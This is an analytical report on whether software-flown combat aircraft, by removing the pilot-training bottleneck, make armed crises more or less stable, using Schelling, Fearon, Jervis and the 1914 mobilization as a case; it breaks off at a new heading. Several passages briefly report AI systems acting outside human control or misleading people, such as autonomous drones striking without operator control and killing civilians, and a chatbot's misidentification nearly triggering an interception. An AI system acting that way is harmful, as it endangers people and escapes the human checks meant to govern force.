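# Faster Force Generation Through Automation and the Risk of Crisis Instability

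## Force generation, pilot training and crisis instability

Force generation is the work of turning people, machines and supplies into military units ready to fight. In an air force, the people usually take the longest to prepare. A fighter pilot needs years of training, so spare aircraft add little without spare pilots. Software that can fly combat aircraft may remove that limit. The US Air Force has ordered production batches of two models of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), its name for uncrewed jets that fly largely by software and accompany crewed fighters under a human's direction. It is aiming for at least 500 of them by 2032, and in December 2026 it sent four to their first large exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

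Replacing pilots with software could make a crisis between armed states more dangerous if it lets one government ready or enlarge its air force much faster than its neighbour. That government would have a reason to act before the neighbour catches up, and the neighbour, knowing this, would have a reason to act sooner still. Writers on war have long made the same argument about the railways and mass armies of 1914. But replacing pilots with software could also make a crisis less dangerous. An air force that can quickly replace its losses is a poorer target for a surprise attack, and a government that trusts its forces to recover has less need to act first.

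### What makes a squadron ready

Some institutions use the term "force generation" more narrowly. Airman magazine's *Line of Effort* describes the US Air Force's version, a 24-month cycle in which units rotate through four six-month phases. NATO applies the term to forces that member states contribute voluntarily. The broad sense covers everything a unit needs before it can fight, and a fighter squadron illustrates most of it.

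The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) uses a notional squadron of twelve aircraft, some of which will be under repair on any given day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), US Air Force aircraft of all types were available 53.9 percent of the time in 2024, down from 72.9 percent in 1994, when the fleet was on average more than fourteen years younger. At the 2024 rate, such a squadron has six or seven aircraft fit to fly. Air forces therefore hold backup aircraft, as well as a reserve against losses.

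Planners count pilots by the crew ratio, the number of trained pilots for each aircraft. They usually want a ratio above one, because a jet can refuel, rearm and fly again while its last pilot rests. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, twelve aircraft need eighteen pilots. The squadron also needs maintainers, spare parts, missiles, bombs, fuel and a base with a working runway.

The scarcest of these limits the pace. A squadron with seven flyable jets and eighteen pilots gains nothing from another pilot, whether human or software. If it had twelve flyable jets and only eight pilots, software able to fly the other four would make its first wave 50 percent larger. The value of an automated pilot therefore depends on whether pilots are the scarcest resource, which varies between air forces and over the course of a war.

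Adding pilots is slow because each stage of their training must follow the last. A recruit learns to fly, then learns a particular fighter, then spends years in a squadron with experienced pilots. The instructors at each stage are pilots the squadrons would like to keep. *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the US Air Force expects about 1,500 new pilots in fiscal 2026 against a shortfall of 2,407. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force* that the shortage of experienced pilots could last twenty years. More money can increase the intake, but it cannot shorten the years a pilot needs to gain experience.

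Pilots also lose skill without practice. *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum* (Stassis, 2026) cites an expert at the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower research group, who said US fighter pilots fly about one sortie (a single flight by a single aircraft) a month. They need about nine a month to count as ready for combat. A squadron with all its pilots may still need weeks of flying to reach full strength.

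Software that can fly one aircraft of a type can be copied to all the others, and unlike a pilot, it does not lose skill without regular flying. This applies only to autonomous aircraft, which carry out part or all of a mission by software. Remotely piloted aircraft still need trained human operators, even if their training is shorter.

The squadron's other requirements stay the same. The US Air Force is only beginning to work out how it will maintain its CCAs (Harper 2026, *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*). The airframes still have to be built, and the Congressional Research Service notes that fighters are typically delivered several years after they are ordered. The Air Force also intends its CCAs to add to crewed fighters rather than replace them, so for now American plans keep pilots and add more aircraft to fly alongside them.

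### Days, months and years

Surge means readying the forces a state already has, and it takes days. Mechanics finish repairs, crews return from leave, and units arm their aircraft and move them to wartime bases. Mobilization is the broader shift of armed forces from a peacetime to a wartime footing, for example by calling up reservists and sending them to the front.

The danger of a quick surge is preemptive war, which a state begins to gain the advantage of moving first, or to deny it to an opponent it expects to move very soon. Suppose one air force needs two days to reach full strength and its rival needs five. The faster side is fully ready three days before its rival, and its leaders may be tempted to attack in that time. The slower side's leaders know this too, so they have a reason to start preparing at the first sign of trouble, or to strike while the other side's jets are still on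 the ground. Aircraft that need no recalled reservists or refresher flying could widen such a gap, or close it if the slower side bought them.

Expansion, the building of a larger force, takes years even for a rich country with its production lines already running. The US Air Force wants to grow from 1,098 fighters in 2026 to 1,558 by 2035. Across all the US services, the fighter fleet will shrink to about 3,000 by 2029 before it grows to 3,600 in 2040, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*.

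The expansion of one state's air force can give a rival a motive for preventive war, which a state begins because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over the coming years. A government that sees a rival pulling ahead may conclude that, if war is likely anyway, it is better to fight now. If the supply of pilots no longer limited growth, an air force could expand as fast as factories and mechanics allowed. Its rival would then face a steeper relative decline and have less time to respond by means other than war.

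In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera explains why preemptive and preventive motives need separate treatment. The pressure to preempt acts on both adversaries, because each does better by moving first. The preventive motive acts only on the declining state, which would rather fight soon, while its rising rival would rather wait. The remedies also differ, since better warning of an attack lowers the risk of preemptive war but does not help a government worried about the balance of power ten years from now.

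Replacement means making up for losses during a war, and is naturally measured by the month. An air force that loses pilots faster than it trains them weakens even if its factories keep up. Replacement therefore governs how long a state can keep fighting, and probably also how readily it starts a war. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a handout for his course at MIT, Van Evera lists the hypothesis that war is least common when its costs are greatest. A government that expects to lose machines rather than people may consider the cost low.

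Johnny Walker, a US submarine officer, applied this idea to uncrewed forces in *On Robots and the Guns of August* (War on the Rocks, 2014). He saw the need to risk American lives as a necessary political obstacle to war, which uncrewed weapons designed for a first strike would remove. He also made a good argument for using uncrewed forces in defence. They leave an attacker with fewer people to kill, so the attacker has less hope of forcing a quick surrender, and the victim's leaders face less public pressure to widen the war in revenge. Whether the ability to lose aircraft without losing crews encourages war may therefore depend on which side has it and what that side built its aircraft to do.

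### Crisis instability

*Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a University of Maryland paper, describes a crisis as a point between peace and war, where opponents make threats, shift forces and change alert levels while their diplomats are still talking. Crisis instability exists when both sides gain by attacking or mobilizing first, so that fear of the other's move can cause a war neither government wants.

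The strength of the pressure depends on the first-move advantage, the difference between a side's prospects if it moves first and its prospects if its opponent does. A government might put its chance of winning at 60 percent if it moves first and 40 percent if the other side does. Each day it waits, it then risks losing 20 percentage points. If the two figures were equal, it could wait and negotiate without reducing its chance of winning.

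Van Evera's book distinguishes a first-strike advantage, which goes to the first side to use force, from a first-mobilization advantage, which goes to the first side to prepare. The speed of force generation most directly affects mobilization. Loading and dispersing aircraft kills nobody, but an opponent that cannot keep pace may decide to attack before the work is done. The Maryland paper makes the related point that seemingly routine preparations can interfere with the political steps governments are taking to avoid war.

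An arms race is a competition in building weapons, usually over years, and Cold War strategists distinguished its stability from stability in a crisis. Two states can race to build shelters and air defences without either gaining anything by attacking first. A race can still contribute to a crisis, chiefly by opening a gap that one side fears will grow.

An automated defence might also fire by accident, misreading a sensor and acting within seconds, without any government having judged that an attack would be to its advantage. Faster force generation does not cause such errors, but the two are linked by how governments respond. Van Evera argues that governments which believe in a first-move advantage are quicker to shoot before checking the facts and keep their forces on higher alert, which makes accidents both more likely and more dangerous. He found very few wars to which an accident or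 false alarm contributed, among them the Second Punic War in 218 BCE, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the First World War.

### The comparison with 1914

The First World War is the usual example because it seems to show both the preemptive and the preventive danger. The historian Francis Gavin lays out the standard account in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, though he thinks political rivalries caused the war, not railways. In that account, railways could carry mass armies to the front quickly, and Germany planned to defeat France before turning on Russia, so a head start for its enemies would have ruined the plan. Each government had a reason to mobilize first, the timetables were rigid, and one mobilization seemed to require the next, which left diplomats little time. Germany also feared that French and Russian railway building would soon erase its lead. In 2014 Walker extended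 the comparison to uncrewed forces, warning that American and Chinese plans to blind each other at the outset would leave far less time than the fourteen days he gave for mobilization in 1914.

### Lead, concealment and payoff

Whether faster force generation makes it worthwhile to move first depends on how large a lead the first mover gains, how well it can hide that lead, and what it can achieve with it. These factors are adapted from Van Evera's account of the sources of first-move advantage. All three must favour moving first, because even a large, secret lead gives no reason to hurry if it achieves nothing.

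If the air forces that need two and five days to prepare start at the same time, the faster one is ready three days earlier. If the slower one starts a day late because it takes that long to notice its rival's preparation, the lead grows to four days. This delay is the detection lag, the time between the start of one side's secret preparation and the other side's discovery of it.

The railway comparison fits least well on concealment. Gavin points out that a state could not hide its railways. Aircraft, shelters and mechanics are also hard to hide, but the software that makes an aircraft fit for a new mission is not. An air force with fewer reservists to call up also gives one less sign that it is preparing.

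How much a side could gain in four days depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. Four days might be enough to decide the air war if the enemy's aircraft were parked in rows in the open. If the aircraft were in hardened shelters at many bases, the side that moved first might achieve little, and starting the war would still turn neutral states against it and rouse the enemy's public to fight.

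Governments often misjudge the size, secrecy and payoff of a lead. Van Evera writes in his handout that real first-move advantages are very rare but the illusion of them is common, and a government that believes a lead exists will act on that belief even if it is wrong. For any crisis, analysts therefore have to estimate all three twice, once from the facts and once from what the leaders believed at the time.

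## When moving first pays: the theory

Van Evera (1984) described lead, concealment and payoff more exactly in *The Cult of the Offensive*, an article on the origins of the First World War. He measured the lead by how much a secret move would change the ratio of forces, and the payoff by how much valuable territory the new ratio would let the side that moved conquer or defend.

A faster surge also leaves an opponent less time to attack before it is finished. A worried neighbour has five days to interrupt a five-day surge, but almost no time if the surge takes one night. To counter a one-night surge, the neighbour must either strike before any surge begins or keep its own forces permanently ready.

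In air combat, a modest change in the ratio of forces can matter a great deal. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND, advises the US military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the report's central example, in which 950 cheaper drones defeat 300 superb autonomous fighters, even though each fighter can destroy nine opponents for every one lost. The result fits a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. When every aircraft can fire at any opponent, a force's strength is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500.

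By the same rule, two equal air forces of 100 aircraft each would destroy one another. If one of them had secretly readied 50 more, it would destroy all 100 opposing aircraft and lose only about 38. Real air battles never continue until one side is completely destroyed, because aircraft cannot always find a target and commanders withdraw before they lose everything. But the rule shows why a temporary lead in numbers could tempt a government to attack.

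An attacker that wins the air battle may still gain no territory. The enemy's army may hold its ground without air cover, or the enemy may rebuild its air force before the attacker's army makes progress. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 40 of a state's 100 aircraft. The attacker has ten months to exploit its success if the state can replace four aircraft a month, but only two months if it can replace 20.

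### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that states that want only to keep what they have may still end up fighting, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer reasoned that a British railway would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian one would give Russia an offensive advantage. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. The writer favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

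According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. This difference is hard to see in aircraft that depend on software, because an airframe looks the same in a satellite photograph whether its software is for air defence or deep strikes. Walker conceded in War on the Rocks that many uncrewed systems built for defence would also be useful in an attack.

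The dilemma is also milder when defence has the advantage over offence, and Jervis split this balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to attack or to wait to be attacked, given the forces both sides already have, which affects crises. An air force may cost less to defend than to beat, which would calm an arms race, and still lose most of its aircraft on the ground to whoever strikes first.

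The advantages of offence and of striking first can also differ from one kind of force to another. Jervis notes that on the Western Front in 1939 the armies rushed to defensive positions and only the air forces had any reason to strike first, but they were too weak to carry out the plans that people had dreamed of and feared.

Jervis also considered how much a state suffers when another cheats it. A state that cannot be destroyed by a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence of a threat. He thought the best situation was one in which a state would lose little if another cheated it but would lose a great deal if cooperation broke down, for instance in a long war. Automated replacement meets the first condition but works against the second, because a government that can quickly rebuild its air force also has less to fear from a long war.

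Rapid replacement also reassures a government only if it expects a long war. Jervis argues that where offence has the advantage, states expect short wars and cannot count on their factories to get new weapons to the troops before the fighting ends.

### Fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear alone could drive two sides to attack (Schelling 1958, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, RAND; later a chapter of Schelling 1980, *The Strategy of Conflict*). His example is an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

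In the simplest model, a government attacks first when the chance of being struck is above a threshold. Suppose it loses nothing if there is peace, 10 if it is struck first, and 4 if it attacks, whatever its opponent was going to do. If it waits, its expected loss is 10 multiplied by the chance of being struck, so it expects to lose less by attacking when that chance is above 4/10, or 40 percent. In general, if it loses *a* by attacking and *b* by being struck first, the threshold is *a/b*. If *b* rises from 10 to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

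Schelling's own formula compares the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly holding back. Attacking an opponent that would have stayed peaceful brings a loss of 4, while failing to attack one that was about to strike brings an extra loss of 6 (10 minus 4). The government should therefore attack when the odds of being struck are better than 4 to 6, which is the same 40 percent threshold as before.

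Shelters, spare runways and quick replacement reduce the cost of being struck, which raises the threshold and makes waiting easier. Uncrewed aircraft reduce the cost of attacking, which lowers the threshold. If expendable aircraft halved both costs, to 2 and 5, the threshold would stay at 40 percent. In this model, automation raises the threshold only if it cuts the cost of being struck by a larger proportion than the cost of attacking.

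Schelling found that rational governments do not frighten each other into war merely by thinking about each other's fears. Suppose both know the basic chance that the other will attack for no good reason. If that chance is below the threshold for both, neither has a reason to attack in self-defence, and each knows this, so their fear does not grow. If it is above the threshold for one government, that government attacks, and its opponent, foreseeing this, attacks too. The outcome therefore changes abruptly from peace to war when the chance crosses either government's threshold.

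When governments depend on imperfect warning, each side's fear increases the other's. In Schelling's example, a warning system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or an attacking plane for a seagull. A more worried government will respond on less evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its opponent sees the higher risk and lowers its own standard of evidence.

How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each government starts with a 3 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both settle at 6 percent. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 30 percent. At 30 percent, a government with a threshold of 40 percent would still wait, but one with a threshold of 20 percent would attack on purpose. Shorter decision times probably strengthen the reaction, because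 officers have less time to check whether a warning is false.

Contrary to military instinct, a state can be better off if it is less able to surprise its enemy. On Schelling's scale, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If a government sees a 60 percent chance that its opponent will attack irrationally, waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The government therefore attacks, the opponent expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the government could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 and it would wait.

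Schelling concluded that such a government should visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By this reasoning, an air force that no longer reveals its preparations by recalling reservists might gain by keeping some other part of them visible.

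### When a peaceful deal exists

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats war as a failure of bargaining. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should normally be some division of the disputed territory that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives several reasons why they sometimes fail to reach one, including that a large first-move advantage can leave no such division.

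Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability *p₁* if it moves first and *p₂* if B does. War costs A *c*ₐ and B *c*ᵦ, in units of the territory's value.

- By attacking first, A can expect *p₁* − *c*ₐ, so it will not accept a smaller share than that.
- By attacking first, B can expect 1 − *p₂* − *c*ᵦ. It will therefore let A have at most *p₂* + *c*ᵦ.
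- A deal exists only if A's minimum is no larger than B's maximum, which means *p₁* − *p₂* ≤ *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ.

In words, the first-move advantage must be no larger than both sides' war costs combined. The table works this through for four cases.

| A's chance of winning, moving first / second | War cost to each side | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
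| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Yes |

Automation can make a deal impossible in two ways. In the second row, faster force generation raises the advantage of moving first from 0.2 to 0.4. In the third row, the odds are the same as in the first, but both sides expect war to do them less harm, perhaps because neither expects to lose many pilots. In the last row, the expected harm stays at this lower level, but both air forces spread their aircraft over many bases, so a first strike achieves less. The advantage shrinks to 0.1 and a deal is possible again.

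Because the two sides' costs of war are added together, a fall in one side's cost can be enough to rule out a deal. If A's cost fell to 0.02 while B's stayed at 0.15, the total of 0.17 would be too small to offset a first-move advantage of 0.2. But if war cost each side half the value of the territory, as a nuclear war surely would, no first-move advantage could rule out a deal.

Even where a deal exists, a first-move advantage makes it harder to find. In the first row, A and B can agree only on shares between 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose each government overrates its own chances by 0.06. A then demands at least 0.51 and B concedes at most 0.49, so they fight. Without a first-move advantage, at odds of 0.5 whoever moves first, the same two governments could still agree on any share from 0.41 to 0.59.

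Weapons that lower the costs of war for everyone look worse in Fearon's model than in Schelling's threshold calculation. Schelling's calculation treats war only as a loss, so cutting both costs in proportion leaves the threshold unchanged. In Fearon's model the winner gains territory, and lower costs make fighting for it more tempting.

The condition also helps explain why crises are dangerous. If moving first always gave an advantage larger than the costs of war, the two states would fight without waiting for a crisis. The more likely danger is a temporary gap in readiness, for example when one side has armed and dispersed its aircraft and the other is a day behind.

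### The case against autonomous weapons

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, would make such gaps more common. They give three reasons why leaders would be more tempted to attack first: attackers would risk few casualties, the weapons could be cheap and disposable, and swarms of them could overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. The first two reduce the cost of war in Fearon's model, and swarming increases the advantage of moving first.

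Altmann and Sauer do not think any of these would be decisive alone. They point out that a cheap weapon is not necessarily used more often. Their case therefore depends heavily on swarms being hard to stop. They list jammers, lasers, microwaves and nets as possible defences, and say it is still unclear how drones will fare against them.

Their other argument concerns accidents. If two swarms faced each other at close range in a crisis, their software would have to react to any sign of attack within a split second, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. American and Soviet warning systems produced several false alarms during the Cold War, but people had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Swarms would raise the same false-alarm problem that Schelling described, with much less time for checking. Stock exchanges have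 faced a similar problem with trading software. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers suspended trading in New York, but no authority above two rival states could halt their swarms.

Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons were not yet in operation, but *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 in which software guided drones to fuel canisters without operator control. One drone missed and killed three civilians. The attack shows that such weapons are now in use, but not that they make states more likely to start wars.

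Altmann and Sauer expected their spiral only between states that both have such weapons. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, also worry about unequal opponents. Like Walker, they think the risk to a government's own soldiers restrains it from going to war, and they argue that without that risk a strong state could attack a weak one with less opposition at home. They expect more small clashes between equals, which could grow into larger wars.

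Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that better technology makes the problem worse, because the public more readily accepts weapons that work well and harm few civilians, which makes them easier for leaders to use. They cite the American company Kratos as an example of where prices are heading, since it has claimed that it could build several hundred of its uncrewed Valkyrie jets a year for $2 million to $5 million each. They recommend keeping a substantial number of people on the battlefield. Their evidence is weak, because they infer the effect on decisions to go to war from the lower political risk to leaders and have no record of such decisions to test it against.

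Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, works through five hypothetical crises and finds both stabilizing and destabilizing effects. In the most relevant one, a US F-35 fighter is patrolling the South China Sea with four autonomous wingmen when a Chinese drone flies dangerously close, and one of the wingmen rams it to protect the pilot. Because nobody has died, both governments find it easier to let the matter rest. Leys notes that Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January 2016 caused an outcry in the United States, while China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone that December did not. But because no pilots are at risk, both governments also send more patrols. He concludes that such crises may become more frequent but less dangerous.

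In another of his scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Moscow blames a software fault. Nobody can check this claim, and the United States can use the doubt as an excuse not to retaliate. In a third, American submersibles that cannot receive messages sink a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire, and China breaks off negotiations. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if it comes with a believable promise to stop, which a state cannot make if it cannot recall its weapons.

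Leys also considers replacing soldiers stationed abroad with machines. American troops in South Korea deter an invasion partly because their deaths would almost force the United States to respond. If robots, which are easier to replace, took over, South Korea might find the American commitment less convincing. Leys suggests that it might then build up its own forces or even develop nuclear weapons.

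### Replies to the case

Four researchers at RAND, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, have examined the wider claim that AI will cause wars. Their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) considers these possibilities:

1. AI shifts the balance of power and gives the stronger side new opportunities for aggression.
2. A state attacks to prevent a rival from gaining such an advantage.
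3. AI reduces the human and material costs of aggression.
4. Economic and social upheaval leads governments to look for enemies abroad.
5. An AI system takes military action by accident or outside human control.
6. AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

The RAND researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight are further safeguards. The nuclear argument fits Fearon's model well, because the prospect of nuclear war greatly raises the cost of fighting in his condition. The argument is weaker for states without nuclear weapons and for small clashes in which neither side expects a nuclear response.

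The third item on the RAND list is the cost argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues. None of the six items is quite the danger Schelling described, in which each of two governments attacks because it fears the other will. A shift in the balance of power comes closest, though it can tempt one side without frightening both. The RAND conclusion is reassuring about AI and major war in general, but less informative about whether fast force generation gives an advantage to the side that moves first.

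Other replies question how large that advantage would be. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at nearly any task. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories, because competing militaries adapt. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on uncrewed warfare, argues that Western countries place too much faith in machines and that fighting with fewer people will not make war cost-efficient. If that is right, autonomous weapons will not bring the savings that worry their critics.

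Fearon himself doubts that advanced AI would make a nuclear-armed state safe to attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that no attacker could realistically test a plan to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, who also worked on the RAND article, replies that leaders who believe a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them may attack, even if the rival could never actually do so.

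There is also disagreement about whether people would restrain escalation. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI systems amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, reports that in spring 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". It is a real example of the sixth item on the RAND list, but it ended as a close call, as the RAND researchers would also predict.

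### Can anyone measure the offense-defense balance?

Much of this theory depends on knowing whether attack or defence has the advantage, and scholars disagree about whether this can be known. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998) that the balance can be measured. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender spends $10 billion and an attacker would have to spend $25 billion to defeat it, the ratio is 2.5, which favours defence.

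Glaser and Kaufmann argue that analysts can estimate this ratio with the methods militaries use to predict the outcome of campaigns. The estimate applies to a particular pair of states, because it depends on geography and the size of their forces as well as technology. They also assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible, which is a problem for the study of crises because governments often act on poor plans and mistaken beliefs. Van Evera argues that in 1914 European leaders thought the balance favoured attack when it actually favoured defence.

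Keir Lieber is more sceptical. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) he tested the theory against railways, improved artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that the technological balance did little to explain who won battles or whether leaders chose war, and that politics mattered more. His criticism is strongest against broad claims that some new weapon "favours the offence". It applies less to estimates of how many aircraft a particular air force would lose if a particular neighbour struck tonight. Analysts can estimate that loss without knowing which side a technology favours in general, and it may matter most in a crisis.

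Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines what happens when both sides enlarge their forces without changing their weapons. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, they found that growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender misses. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker can expect to find 9 usable ones. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50 percent, then falls back to 9 at 90 percent because the defender has repaired nearly everything.

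This matters for air forces because removing the pilot bottleneck mostly means adding aircraft. If air power follows the same pattern, the most dangerous time would be early in a build-up, when both sides have enough uncrewed aircraft to overwhelm a few bases but too few interceptors to protect the rest. Later growth would make a first strike less rewarding.

Air bases may not follow the pattern, however. An attacker can send its whole force against one base, while the defender must spread its interceptors over all of them, so buying more aircraft may never offset this advantage. The defender's best answer is to use more bases, so that no single raid destroys much. Uncrewed aircraft that can take off from short strips or roads would make this easier. If they need long runways and specialist mechanics, the defender would still have a few large targets, however many aircraft it bought.

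## July 1914: railway mobilization

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a member of a secret Serb nationalist group, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary took until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum, and on 28 July it declared war. Russia backed Serbia, France backed Russia and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. After almost a month of slow diplomacy, all four powers mobilized within about a week. That week is the most likely example of fear of an opponent's head start causing a great war, if there has ever been one.

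### How an army multiplied in two weeks

The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform in peacetime. Under conscription, young men served for a few years and then went home as reservists, subject to recall. On mobilization they reported to their depots, collected uniforms and rifles, and boarded trains for the frontier. Van Evera writes that armies could multiply their strength in two weeks this way. Prussia's quick victories between 1864 and 1871 had shown the military value of railways, and according to Gavin they persuaded France and Russia to make better military use of their own.

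Suppose two equal armies each triple in size over fourteen days, adding the same number of men every day. If one starts mobilizing two days before the other, it is 29 percent larger on the day its rival starts, 11 percent larger when it finishes, and equal in size two days later. With a four-day head start, the leads are 57 and 24 percent. Because the lead is temporary, a government gains from it only by attacking quickly or by making its enemy's war plan unworkable before the enemy can start it.

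### The German plan and Liège

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Russia had far more men but needed longer to gather them from its huge territory. Alfred von Schlieffen drew up the German plan in 1905 and 1906 as chief of the general staff. Most of the army would go through Belgium into France while a smaller force and the Austrians held off Russia. Once France had lost, trains would carry the troops east.

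According to Van Evera, German planners based the plan on the belief that France would attack them anyway if they fought Russia, and that the ratio of forces would never be better than in the first weeks. They also believed they could defeat France sooner than Russia because France was closer, and that Britain could not land enough troops in time to save it. If they were right, each day Russia cut from its mobilization left Germany one day less to defeat France.

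The advance also depended on Liège, a fortified Belgian city that controlled an important railway junction. The Germans needed its bridges and tunnels intact, and could get them only by surprising the Belgians. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, wrote before the war that the attack had to come at once, while the ground between the forts was still unfortified. A German mobilization was bound to trigger Belgium's own, and Belgium would fortify that ground as a normal part of mobilizing.

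Special units of the German standing army were therefore to enter Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as the government ordered mobilization, long before most reservists reached the front. Unlike other states, Germany could not mobilize and then wait. The planners kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and perhaps the Kaiser did not know about it. The chancellor therefore did not know how soon a mobilization order would commit the army to an attack.

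The surprise attack on Liège largely worked. The Germans found the city poorly defended and, though it took longer than they had hoped, captured it in time for the advance into France. It is the clearest case in 1914 of a first move that achieved what its planners wanted.

Germany needed such speed because of the plan it had chosen. The elder Moltke, two chiefs of staff before Schlieffen, had intended to defend in the west and make a limited attack on Russia. Under his plan, Germany would not have needed Liège and would have had much less reason to hurry.

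### 25 July to 1 August

The first steps in the crisis were preliminary measures, such as recalling troops from leave, that sped up full mobilization once a government ordered it. The table follows the timings in Van Evera's article. The date of the French general mobilization comes from HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe*.

| Date | What governments did | When their opponents knew |
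|---|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia ordered preliminary measures in telegrams sent between 4 p.m. and 3:26 a.m. France began its own and extended them over the next two days. | Berlin had first reports of the Russian steps early on 26 July and was sure of them by 4 p.m. on 27 July. It seems to have discovered the French ones about two days late. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia announced a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only, for the next day. | At once |
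| 29 July | Russia began its partial mobilization. Germany took preliminary measures. | Both governments gave notice. |
| 30 July | Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. | Rumours reached Berlin late that night, and reliable confirmation came at 11:45 the next morning. |
| 31 July | Germany ordered preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. and gave Russia twelve hours to back down. | At once |
| 1 August | Germany declared war on Russia, ordered general mobilization and entered Luxembourg. France ordered general mobilization. | At once |

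Russia's change from partial to general mobilization is the usual example of railway timetables limiting political choices. After the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, announced the partial mobilization, the generals told him that no plan for one existed and that improvising one would disrupt the railway schedules and delay any later mobilization against Germany. The government then had to choose between calling up the whole army and backing down.

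Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated. They opposed a partial mobilization because it would leave the German frontier open, which may also be why they had never planned one. He adds that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, a more flexible Russian timetable would not have prevented the war.

### What a day was worth

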